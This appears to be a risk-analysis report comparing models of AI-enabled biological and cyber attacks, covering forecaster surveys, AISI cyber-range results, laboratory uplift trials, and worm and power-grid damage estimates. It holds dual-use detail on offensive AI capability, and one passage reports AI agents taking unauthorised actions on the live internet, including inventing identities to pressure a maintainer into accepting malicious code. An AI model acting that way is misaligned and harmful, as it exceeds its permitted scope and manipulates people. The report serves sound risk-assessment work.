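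The fivefold increase is similar to the sevenfold increase in Righetti's model, but the two estimates cover different events. Including states, terrorist groups and laboratory accidents should raise the survey's figure, though excluding epidemics with 10,000 to 100,000 deaths should lower it. Righetti suggests that accidents explain part of the gap between 0.15% and 0.3%. If accidents make up much of the 0.3%, the survey's figure for deliberate attacks could be well below the model's.

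The two exercises also share evidence. Righetti helped write the survey, used its answers to guide several of the model's factors, and recruited the five superforecasters from its participants. But the survey's respondents hadn't seen the model's estimates, and Righetti reports not having known their answer for the total when making the model's estimate of it. The survey is therefore a better check on the model than the 11 reviews, but it is only partly independent.

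Most participants expected AI to pass the virology test after 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, OpenAI's o3 had already passed it by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers implied an annual risk of about 1.5% once AI had passed the test.

A later survey suggests that forecasters didn't draw that conclusion. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, questioned 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists after AI had passed the test. Their median estimate for a similar event was again 0.3%, and it fell to 0.2% once they learned that AI had helped novices less than expected in a laboratory trial. Many of them may not have taken part in the first survey, so the result doesn't necessarily mean that anyone changed their mind. But people may also overestimate how alarmed they will be when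 a hypothetical test result becomes real.

The spread of answers in the later survey matters more than the median. A quarter of the forecasters put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter put it at 1% or more, a two-hundredfold difference, although they all had access to much the same public evidence. Righetti's model would give about the lower figure with the appendix's estimate of intent, and it gives about the upper figure with AI.

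In the first survey, the median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus. That fell to 0.4% if AI companies also kept their models' weights private and protected the models against users' attempts to bypass safeguards, and if companies that make DNA had to screen customers and orders. Righetti's AI scenario has no such additional safeguards, so its 1.05% is an estimate of what could happen without them, not a forecast.

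### Would ten quiet years settle it?

Suppose one forecaster puts the annual risk at 0.15% and another at 1%, and ten years pass without an epidemic of this kind. The first estimate implied a 98.5% chance of that outcome (0.9985^10), and the second implied a 90.4% chance (0.99^10). The outcome was therefore about 1.09 times as likely under the lower estimate. An observer who began by thinking the two estimates equally likely to be right would now give the lower one a 52% chance.

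At this rate, the evidence would take about 270 years to favour the lower estimate by ten to one. AI will change long before then, so the risk would not stay constant during the test.

An epidemic in a particular year would be more informative, favouring the 1% estimate by almost seven to one. But investigators would first have to establish that a lone attacker had caused it, and by then thousands or millions of people might have died. In Oregon, health officials took a year to learn that a local outbreak was an attack.

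Earlier steps in the chain happen more often. If Righetti's rates of intent are right, about 26 people would make a serious attempt in ten years without AI, and about 52 with it. Someone with a complete record of these attempts could probably tell these two rates apart. The public record is far from complete, but police and intelligence agencies may know of more cases. Righetti thinks they may be better placed than outside researchers to narrow down how many people would try.

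## Testing attackers' success in cyber ranges and laboratories

Researchers can learn something about attackers' chances of success by staging part of an attack. In cybersecurity, they have AI systems attack simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges, and score the results. In biology, they run uplift trials, which compare how well people do the same task with and without AI help. Righetti's AI scenario assumed a certain result from a future laboratory trial, and researchers have since run a fairly similar trial.

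A cyber range test measures how likely an AI system is to succeed on its own, while an uplift trial measures how much AI changes people's success.

### A 32-step attack on a simulated company

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a range called The Last Ones, which Folkerts and colleagues described in 2026. It simulates a company network with about 20 machines spread over four parts. The attacker starts inside the network and has to steal data from a protected internal database. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to do this.

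The AI system works alone, using a simple control program and a standard set of hacking tools. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the 32 steps form nine milestones, and each run's score depends on how far it gets through them. A run can use at most 100 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Using all of them costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6.

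| Model | Release | Average steps completed | Full completions | 95% interval for the completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 | 0% to 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
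| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | – | – | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |

Most of these counts come from Anterola and colleagues, who took the GPT-5.5 result from OpenAI's report. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports 3 completions in 10 attempts for GPT-5.5. The difference between OpenAI's result and AISI's could easily be due to chance.

Ten runs are too few for precise estimates. Anterola and colleagues put the completion rate of Claude Opus 4.6 below 5%, but a model with a 20% completion rate would still fail all ten runs about 11% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5's zero completions in 15 runs are weaker evidence than they appear, because only five of those runs had the full token budget. The increase from 3 to 6 completions between the two versions of Mythos Preview isn't firm evidence of improvement either. If both versions were equally good, a gap at least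 that large would appear more than a third of the time. But AISI is probably right that the later version is better, since it also solved a second range, which simulates industrial control systems, in 3 of 10 attempts, and the first version never solved that range.

When few attempts complete the whole attack, the average number of steps completed is more informative than the number of full completions. This average rose from 11 to 16 between the two Opus models, although neither completed the attack. But modellers can't use it directly as a probability of success, because an intruder who completes 22 of the 32 steps still doesn't get the data.

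The success probability also depends on the token budget. Anterola and colleagues report that raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. A criminal hoping for a six-figure ransom has no reason to limit spending to $85, so the completion rates may be too low for such attackers.

### A harder range with no planted route

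The designers of The Last Ones put weaknesses into the network for the attacker to find. AISI's newer range, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberate way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs (Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026)). GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth (EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026)).

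AISI's hardened cyber range simulates a company that does sensitive research, and the models had to take control of the research division's Windows systems. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026). GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The models had to form and test hypotheses about the defences and build some of their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

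Twelve successes in 12 runs give a 95% interval of 74% to 100% for the success rate of attacks on this one network. Running the same range again shows how consistent a model is, but not how often it would succeed against other companies, because the sample includes only one target.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, covers more varied targets. It describes 226 challenges on real, current software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 and the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, but neither solved any in the most difficult category. In a separate set of ten multi-stage attacks, GPT-6 Astra's average success rate was 59%, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and it solved nine of the ten at least once. Irregular found no success against fully hardened targets, so the 12 out of 12 result on Zero Energy doesn't carry over to every well-protected system.

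Irregular also tested individual skills. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all its attempts at finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra scored 52% at evading detection and Sol scored 51%. The comparison is rough because the company used only 22 small challenges in total. Still, evading detection, which hardly improved, matters much more on a network with defenders than in AISI's ranges.

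### Trials on paper and on screen

The first biological uplift trials tested planning, because plans are safe to collect and quick to grade. In 2024, Mouton, Lucas and Guest of the RAND Corporation had small teams plan biological attacks with and without the chatbots of the time. They found no significant difference in the quality of the plans.

Anthropic then ran its own trials, which gave participants up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon and limited a control group to the internet (Anthropic). According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), the groups in Anthropic's 2025 trial had just eight to ten people each, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

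A later Anthropic trial tested how much AI helped people with virology. *Section 2*, a set of outside notes on the company's safety report for Mythos Preview, gives an average score of 0.27 for the control group and 0.68 for the best group with AI, about 2.5 times as high. But the plans people wrote with Mythos Preview contained an average of 4.3 critical failures, down from 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6. If a single critical failure would stop a plan from working, as the name suggests, a plan could earn two-thirds of the points and have no chance of success. A risk chain therefore can't use the ratio of scores as a ratio of success probabilities.

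Getting larger samples is mainly a matter of effort. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a planning study with 527 teams across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside review of Anthropic's safety report for Claude Mythos 5.1, urges the company to run larger trials with people. The review also notes that Anthropic already treats this model as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training. The company's newest tests therefore focus on whether AI can replace or speed up experts, and do little to measure how much it helps beginners.

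*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports on beginners who were given biology problems to solve on a computer. Their accuracy was about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, or roughly 3.4 times as high. The paper describes them as 4.16 times more accurate with AI, but that figure is an odds ratio (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), which compares the number of correct answers per wrong answer.

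The gain disappeared in one of the tests, where the beginners scored 0.58 without AI and 0.53 with it. They had received the key scientific paper for that test, and the researchers suspect that AI had mostly helped people find the right literature. If so, the uplift depends a lot on which materials the control group already has.

### 153 beginners in a laboratory

Good written answers to biology questions don't show that someone can do the laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), including Righetti, tested whether AI helps novices do that work. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, who could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a Massachusetts laboratory over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Half of the participants, chosen at random, could use the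 internet but not AI. The rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that block dangerous biology.

Participants worked alone, with goals but no instructions. The main measure was how many completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The people judging the samples didn't know which group each came from.

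Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate to about a quarter or multiplied it by as much as 2.6.

The trial was less informative than hoped because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it. Experts and superforecasters, surveyed separately, expected 12% and 27%. At the observed rates, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

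The other results look somewhat better for AI. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the people with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, and they did so about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. In a statistical model that combined all the tasks, people with AI were an estimated 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison. The estimate is also for a single task, and modest gains can compound over a project with many tasks.

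The trial's planned comparison is evidence against the gain of ten percentage points that Righetti's AI scenario assumes for science graduates. The difference was −1.4 points, with a 95% interval of about −10 to +7 by a standard calculation. The people and tasks in the trial weren't quite the same as in the scenario, but the AI of mid-2025 probably fell short of what the scenario assumes.

Whether the result still holds for newer models depends on why AI helped so little. One explanation is that the work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people pick up by doing laboratory work and can't easily get from text. Two findings fit this explanation. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and people who used AI more did no better at growing cells.

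Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found another reason when they and a colleague read the participants' chats. The models had often given wrong advice, for example about which materials to use. This agrees with Hong and colleagues' observation that the AI group asked for materials sooner but asked for the right ones no more often. Models from 2026 give more accurate advice on these points.

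*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) goes further and argues that inexperience is a weak barrier. The trial partly supports this. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be difficult because it relies on hands-on skill, but more than half of the beginners managed it with only the internet. Much of the missing uplift may therefore have been due to errors that newer models no longer make. But correct advice helps only if beginners can recognise and follow it, and rereading old chats can't test whether they would.

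### Why ranges produce results faster

| | The Last Ones | Laboratory trial |
|---|---|---|
| Who attempts the task | An AI system alone | Beginners, half of them with AI |
| Comparison group | None | Beginners with only the internet |
| Number of attempts | Usually 10 per model | 153 people over eight weeks |
| Part of an attack | From inside the network to the theft of data | Three separate laboratory tasks |
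| Substitute for the real thing | A simulated network without defenders | A harmless virus in a fully equipped laboratory |

More runs of a cyber range cost little. At $85 each, 100 runs would cost $8,500 and would be enough to measure a completion rate of about 50% to within ten percentage points. By contrast, participants in the laboratory trial worked about 22,600 hours in total, and the trial would have needed nearly 900 people to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

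Ranges also make it quicker to test new models, since AISI can rerun the same attack whenever a company releases one. Hong and colleagues, by contrast, published their results six months after the last laboratory session, in the same month that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6.

A simulated network can contain every stage of a break-in, and AISI can restore it afterward. Testing a whole biological attack would require making and releasing a dangerous pathogen, so safe trials use harmless substitutes and leave steps out. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and didn't ask participants to combine the tasks into one project.

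The laboratory trial does have the advantage of a control group, which lets it measure uplift, whereas the cyber ranges show only what AI can do. Nobody has reported how often criminals without AI would complete The Last Ones, and the 20-hour estimate is for experts. Zorz points out that AISI also didn't measure how much the models it tested would help a human attacker in Zero Energy.

### From a simulated network to a real one

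Both AISI ranges leave out some of what a real intruder has to do. The Last Ones starts with the attacker already inside the network. Zero Energy was meant to be harder to get into, but a setup mistake let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones.

In the ransomware model, criminals get into a network 60% of the time and, once inside, complete the other eight steps about 11% of the time. The 11% is a judgement about attacks on real companies, so it would be a mistake to replace it with the 60% that Mythos Preview achieved on The Last Ones, a network with no active defenders. Doing so would raise the chance of a successful attack from 6.4% to 36%.

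The Last Ones cyber range has no active defenders or defensive software, and attackers face no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* therefore concludes only that the model can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access. The Zero Energy network has automated protection on its machines but no security team, and AISI had to turn off one of Windows' built-in safeguards because it worked badly in the simulation. The network also has no cloud services or real users, unlike most companies' networks.

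*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre et al., 2026) argues that tests now probably need defenders who can detect and counter an attack. Such tests would cost more, and their results would depend on the defenders' skill. David Slater, co-founder of a company that tests security with AI, told Axios in July 2026 that researchers were still "very far away" from measuring danger in a real environment (*AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*). Zero Energy has since narrowed that gap but not closed it.

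How much this matters depends on the victim. A bank may have people watching its network around the clock, while a firm with 100 employees may have nobody watching at night. A weakly defended range could be a reasonable model of many ransomware victims. Ransomware groups also choose their targets, so their AI only has to work against the weakest companies they can find, and a range built to resemble an average company would understate their success.

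Attackers may also not have the same AI as the testers. AISI disabled the models' safeguards for the Zero Energy test, but criminals using a public service would first have to get around them. They could instead download an open-weight model, which anyone can run and modify. GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model AISI had tested by summer 2026, got about as far in The Last Ones as Claude Opus 4.5, which was seven months older and never finished it. A result from the newest model may therefore show what criminals will be able to do some months later.

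AISI's testing also led to a few unplanned attempts against real targets. According to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances*, AI agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, 17 of them by Claude Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent invented online identities to press a software project's maintainer into accepting malicious code, but the maintainer refused. Neither range includes a person who can refuse in this way. All 19 attempts failed, but they don't provide a usable success rate because they came from only ten runs and mostly from one model.

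Better data on cyberattacks could be collected. Companies already pay testers to break into their working networks, and AISI plans to track how such tests perform on real systems when they use AI. The results would include real defenders and many different targets.

### From a harmless virus to an epidemic

The biological trial is much further from a real attack, and its control group shows how much easier the test was. With only the internet, 6.6% of beginners completed the core tasks in the equivalent of about four full-time weeks, compared with the 0.8% that the Forecasting Research Institute's respondents expected of science graduates after three months. The 6.6% figure is probably far too high an estimate of the share of people able to make a dangerous virus.

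The ratio between the success rates of the trial's two groups may apply outside the trial better than either rate does, because a well-equipped laboratory helps both groups. Multiplying the ability of both groups of amateurs in Righetti's model by 1.4, the trial's estimate of this ratio, would increase the annual risk of an epidemic from 0.16% to about 0.18%. Using the upper limit of 2.62 would increase it to 0.23%, still far below the 1.1% in the AI scenario.

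Even that range is too narrow for a forecast, because it covers only the uncertainty from the small number of participants. The trial gave old models to beginners working to a fixed deadline, and Hong and colleagues warn against using its results as a worst-case estimate. The trial also left out steps such as planning and finding suppliers, where AI might help a real attacker more or less than it helped participants in the laboratory.

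The trial also didn't include biologists with doctorates, who account for most of the risk without AI in Righetti's model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the research, suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more from AI than beginners, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers. A trial with trained biologists would test this, but it would need harder tasks, because many of them could already complete the existing ones without help.

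Larger trials could narrow the range of estimates for laboratory skill within a year or two. They would not measure how likely an attacker is to avoid the police or how likely a released virus is to spread. A company can invite testers to attack its live network, but nobody can ethically run the last steps of a biological attack to measure how often they succeed.

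## Computer worms and power-grid attacks

Some cyberattacks, like biological attacks, are so rare that they are hard to model. A computer worm is malicious software that copies itself between machines without further work by the attacker. Two worms released in 2017 may have done more economic damage than any other cyberattack, but nothing similar happened in the next eight years. Hackers have also attacked power grids, though never on a scale close to a national disaster.

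*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) estimates how much AI could add to the damage from worms that wipe or encrypt data. Its model has three factors for each type of attacker and is even smaller than GovAI's epidemic model, which Righetti built the year before.

### Two worms from one leak

In April 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools it had stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA). One of them, EternalBlue, took over computers through a flaw in Windows file sharing. Microsoft had released a fix a month earlier, but many users hadn't installed it.

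North Korea's WannaCry worm appeared on 12 May. It spread using EternalBlue and encrypted files on about 230,000 computers in seven hours, until a researcher triggered a kill switch in its code by registering a nonsense web address. Russia's NotPetya followed on 27 June. It entered through accounting software that 80% of Ukrainian firms used, and it spread within organisations but not between them. It still reached about 670,000 computers, a quarter of them outside Ukraine.

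Halstead and Righetti conclude that the main obstacle to such worms is obtaining an "elite exploit," code that takes over a computer remotely without any action by its user, gives the attacker at least administrator privileges, and works on more than 10 million systems. NSA analysts reportedly spent almost a year on the EternalBlue exploit, and brokers pay $1 million to $7 million for similar ones, while software to encrypt a victim's files costs about $1,000. Nobody had released a major data-damaging worm in the eight years before EternalBlue leaked, but two states did so within eleven weeks of the leak.

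But the EternalBlue leak also suggests that exploits aren't the only obstacle. Any hacker could download the exploit, yet no amateur turned it into a comparable worm before most users had installed the fix. Even North Korea's state hackers made serious mistakes in their code. An amateur might therefore need more from AI than the exploit, though the best evidence on this question comes from a single leak.

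### Capability, willingness and damage

The model divides attackers into five classes. For each class it multiplies three factors: the chance that its members could build a worm, the chance that at least one of them would release it that year if able, and the damage. It covers only the first major worm of the year, because that attack might prompt better security or inspire imitators.

Building a worm consists of writing the exploit and doing everything else. The table gives the researchers' own median estimates for each part. For willingness, it also gives the medians from a survey of cybersecurity experts and superforecasters.

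| Attackers | Could write the exploit | Could do the rest | Would attack (researchers) | Would attack (experts) | Would attack (superforecasters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyists | 0% | 1% | 99% | 90% | 99% |
| Individual professionals | 0.1% | 8% | 85% | 85% | 99% |
| Teams of about ten, such as criminal groups | 6% | 33% | 4% | 60% | 90% |
| Second-tier states, such as North Korea | 33% | 100% | 4% | 57% | 18% |
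| Top states, such as the US, China and Russia | 95% | 100% | 3% | 35% | 5% |

The researchers estimate a 2.9% chance that a top state releases a worm in a given year (95% × 100% × 3%), and a 1.3% chance for second-tier states. The other three classes add less than 0.1%, because the people most willing to attack can't write the exploit. The estimated chance of at least one attack is about 4% a year.

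The same calculation gives 38% with the experts' median answers and 26% with the superforecasters'. Two major data-damaging worms appeared between 2009 and 2025, a rate of about 13% a year. Much of the disagreement comes from the estimates of willingness. If the experts had put the top states' willingness at 3% instead of 35%, their total would fall from 38% to 11%.

Past worms are decent evidence that some amateurs are willing to launch such attacks. The researcher Tom Johansmeyer's list of major worms includes 13 from 1999 to 2004, when security was weaker, and lone hackers probably wrote most of those with a known or suspected author. One of them, ILOVEYOU, infected about 50 million computers, and its author apparently wanted to prove a skill. The world may have a million hobbyist hackers, so somebody would very likely release another major worm if they could.

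NotPetya is the only major data-damaging worm from a top state in 26 years, a rate of 4% a year, and WannaCry is the only one from a second-tier state. This count excludes worms built for spying or physical sabotage, such as Stuxnet, which the US and Israel used to damage Iranian nuclear centrifuges. No criminal group is known to have released a worm that it expected to cause wide destruction. The experts' 60% and the researchers' 4% for these groups are therefore both judgements about motives.

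States have good reasons not to release worms. Worms are hard to control, and NotPetya hit companies in Russia. Worms are also a poor way to make money. WannaCry's payment addresses received only about $250,000, while North Korea stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in a targeted attack. Using a secret exploit in a worm also reveals the exploit, which usually ends its value for spying.

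This last reason makes the evidence from the leak harder to interpret, because Russia and North Korea may have been unable to write an elite exploit, or may have had some and not wanted to waste them. In the second case, AI that made exploits easier to write could make states more willing to attack as well as more able. The worm model leaves willingness unchanged when AI improves, whereas Righetti's epidemic model doubles it for everyone without a biology doctorate.

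### If AI could write the exploits

The AI scenario assumes a test has shown that 25% of individual professional hackers can use AI to write an elite exploit within three months of full-time work. It also assumes that anyone can download the AI and that it has no safeguards. The formula for the added damage leaves out the benefit to defenders, although the same AI could help them find and fix flaws first.

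If AI improved only the professionals' ability to write exploits, their chance of a successful attack would rise from almost nothing to 1.7% (25% × 8% × 85%), and the researchers' total would rise from about 4% to 6%. If AI also let half of these hackers do the rest of the work, the total would be about 14%. Halstead and Righetti think an AI that writes elite exploits would probably be good at the other tasks too, so a test of exploits alone would miss much of the uplift.

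The formula also works poorly for large groups. It treats all members of a class as equally able, but in this scenario only some can write the exploit. An 85% chance of at least one willing attacker corresponds to an average of 1.9 willing attackers a year. If 2% of professionals (25% × 8%) could build a worm, and the willing ones were as skilled as the rest, the chance that at least one of them could build a worm would be 3.7%, about twice the formula's answer. The researchers acknowledge that a separate factor for the number of attackers might have been better.

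Using their own estimates and the survey's, they conclude that AI of this kind would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first major worm. They also asked the survey's participants for the totals directly:

| Median estimate for 2026 | Without the AI advance | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage: experts | 12% | 41% |
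| The same: superforecasters | 5% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all such worms: experts | $15 billion | $67 billion |
| The same: superforecasters | $10 billion | $33 billion |

The survey was a pilot, and its estimates are not robust. Eight experts and 13 superforecasters took part in the first round in summer 2025. Only four experts answered the second round, which supplied the estimates of capability and willingness. The organisers had chosen experts who were easy to reach, and participants had no chance to discuss their answers as they would in a Delphi study.

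Unlike the reviewers of Righetti's epidemic model, the participants in the worm study's survey read a summary of the evidence without seeing the researchers' estimates. Their agreement with the researchers on capability still means little, because the researchers moved several of their own uncertain estimates towards the survey's answers.

Halstead and Righetti consider the survey's estimate of expected damage without the AI advance, $10 billion to $15 billion a year, implausible. WannaCry and NotPetya together have caused an average of less than $1 billion of damage a year since 2009. Part of the difference comes from extreme outcomes, since the median participant in each group gave about a 0.1% chance to losses of $1 trillion to $10 trillion. That alone adds $1 billion to $10 billion a year to expected damage.

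The experts expected AI to reach the scenario's level in 2031 or 2032, and the superforecasters in 2029 or 2030 (the report gives both years for each group). Those forecasts already look too late. Claude Opus 4.6 had turned a set of flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, and in April 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had done so 181 times. None of the exploits Anthropic described met all four conditions for an elite exploit, but the researchers couldn't rule out that a freely downloadable version of such a model would reach the scenario's level.

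### How large could the losses be?

Even the damage from the two known worms is uncertain. The estimate of about $10 billion for NotPetya relies mainly on one academic study, which added $1.8 billion in losses at eight companies to a $7.3 billion fall in revenue further down their supply chains. The study left out Ukrainian companies, although Ukraine had three-quarters of the infections. A second method starts from a Ukrainian minister's claim that the worm cost 0.5% of the country's output, and produces a worldwide estimate of only $2.6 billion.

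Halstead and Righetti scaled up the losses of English hospitals to estimate WannaCry's cost at about $1 billion. They got an upper limit of $4 billion by assuming that each infection cost as much as a NotPetya infection. In a footnote, they scaled up the health service's losses in another way and got $4.4 billion to $68 billion.

Both worms could easily have been worse. WannaCry's infections doubled about every 1.2 hours before the researcher found the kill switch, so another four hours at that pace would have multiplied them by ten. Small differences in luck or in the defenders' speed can therefore change a worm's losses enormously, which gives those losses a heavy tail.

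If damage had kept growing with infections, it would have reached $210 billion after eight more hours. After 13 hours, with every vulnerable computer infected, it would have reached $3.9 trillion. The researchers think these figures are too high because defenders would have disconnected machines, and because a company that has lost a tenth of its computers may already have stopped work, so losing the rest would cost it less.

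The researchers' other worst-case estimates are lower. The insurance market Lloyd's described three hypothetical worms that would cost $85 billion to $193 billion. The researchers put the cost of replacing 5% of the world's computers at $25 billion, but their inputs, 100 million computers at $500 each, give $50 billion. They settle on roughly $150 billion as the most damage a worm could cause today. The low end of their range is $10 billion in the chapter on damage but $1 billion in the final calculation.

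Loss estimates for older worms are too unreliable to show how heavy the tail of the loss distribution is. Johansmeyer lists losses of $65 billion for the SoBig worm of 2003 and $67 billion for MyDoom in 2004, which would make each several times as costly as NotPetya. But estimates for SoBig at a single congressional hearing ranged from $500 million to $30 billion, and Johansmeyer deliberately used the highest figure available. Many of the largest early estimates came from one security company that kept its model secret.

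Data on individual companies is better. The average loss from a malicious data breach was 44 times the median in the commercial database that Shevchenko and colleagues analysed, while the average death toll was 64 times the median in Cirillo and Taleb's list of epidemics. By this crude measure, the two kinds of loss are about equally uneven. The comparison covers only breaches with a recorded loss, and it is weak evidence about worms because they can hit thousands of companies at once.

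Rare events still account for a smaller share of total harm in cybersecurity than in epidemics. The $10 billion in damage from NotPetya is about 2% of GovAI's estimate of the annual global cost of cybercrime, and even a worm that caused $150 billion in damage would add only 30% to one year's total. Frequent, smaller crimes therefore account for most of the long-run average loss, unless a single attack could cause trillions of dollars in damage.

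### A week without power for 100 million people

The worm scenario requires one difficult skill that an AI company can test for. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* finds no such skill for an attack causing $100 billion in damage, the level OpenAI uses in its safety policy. The attack would have to leave around 100 million people without power for roughly a week. That is about 10,000 times the disruption caused by the largest recorded cyberattack on a grid, which would therefore be equivalent to 280,000 people losing power for six hours.

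Attackers could physically damage critical equipment, or start a blackout that spreads through the grid and then keep the power off. Either would require many kinds of expertise and coordinated attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets. Breaking into a system is only a small part of the work. In December 2025, hackers broke into Polish power plants and renewable energy management systems, but defenders avoided a blackout, according to Power Magazine.

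The scenario is a poor trigger for costly safeguards against it. An AI system that let a less skilled group organise such an attack would probably pose more serious risks in other areas, so a company that waited for this ability to appear would be acting late. The most capable states may already be able to carry out the attack, and it is unclear how much AI would add to the risk from them.

GovAI considers an attack causing $10 billion in damage qualitatively easier than a much larger one, and a more useful basis for a threshold. If damage is proportional to the number of people affected, such an attack would still leave 10 million people without power for a week, about 1,000 times the disruption of any past attack. But it would need less coordination, so AI might enable it before enabling much worse attacks.

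The cost of a blackout of a given size is also uncertain. Insurance Journal describes a scenario by Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge in which 93 million Americans lose power at a cost of $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in the most extreme version. Even the lower figure is about $2,600 per person, compared with $1,000 in GovAI's scenario.

Johansmeyer (2025) argues in *Lights Out* that a large cyberattack on the grid is extremely difficult and that the fear of one may exceed the risk. In 2017, however, the Council on Foreign Relations thought that American security measures were unlikely to stop a determined and capable attacker, and that a state might plausibly attack the grid even without an open conflict.

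For top states, willingness to attack matters more than skill. In the worm model, they already have a 95% chance of being able to write an elite exploit, so perfect AI could raise the risk from them by only about a twentieth. Replacing the researchers' 3% estimate of their willingness with the experts' 35% raises that risk almost twelvefold. The same applies to grid attacks if these states already have the skill, because fear of retaliation or escalation is then their main restraint.

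That fear could fade in a war. Halstead and Righetti used forecasts that put the annual chance of war between top cyber powers at 0.4% to 4%. They guessed that such a war would have a 20% to 50% chance of leading to a destructive worm. This gives a yearly risk of 0.1% to 2%, a range that no test of an AI system's hacking skill could narrow.

### How close are these attacks to epidemics?

Two worms in 16 years is about as small a sample as Righetti's count of two events in 30 years that resembled an attempt to start an epidemic. At a 95% confidence level, it is consistent with any rate from one worm every two years to one every 66 years. If both worms are treated as results of the same leak, and so as one event, the range widens to between one event every three years and one every 630 years. But because the worms succeeded, researchers can study a complete attack and its losses, whereas nobody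 has observed an attack that caused an epidemic.

The 90% intervals for expected damage from worms span a factor of ten to 100, compared with about 250 for expected deaths in the epidemic model. The worm intervals are narrower partly because the calculations for the experts and superforecasters used a damage range that the researchers had chosen. The participants also disagreed far more than their medians suggest, with estimates of willingness running from close to zero to more than 60% for every class of attacker.

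The largest difference is in how much harm an attack can do. A worm can infect only computers with the flaw it exploits, and Halstead and Righetti think that 90% of the users of widely used software install a fix within two weeks to three months of its release. Victims can also restore data from backups that the worm didn't reach. At the $8.75 million per death that Righetti used, the smallest epidemic in the model, with 10,000 deaths, would cost about $88 billion, more than half the cost of the worst-case worm. An epidemic with the model's average of 2.5 million deaths would cost about $22 trillion. The worm estimates leave out deaths, such as those in hospitals that lose their computers, but a worm would have to kill millions of people to cost as much as the average epidemic.

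## One method applied to cyber and biological risk

Researchers have mostly modelled cyber and biological attacks separately, so some of the differences in the results may come from how researchers model the attacks rather than from the attacks themselves. In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues applied the same formula to both, multiplying attempts per year by the probability of success and the harm per success. For cyberattacks, they proposed a safety threshold and estimated that AI at the level of Claude Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion of harm a year if anyone could use it. For biological attacks, they found the evidence too limited to propose a threshold or estimate the added harm.

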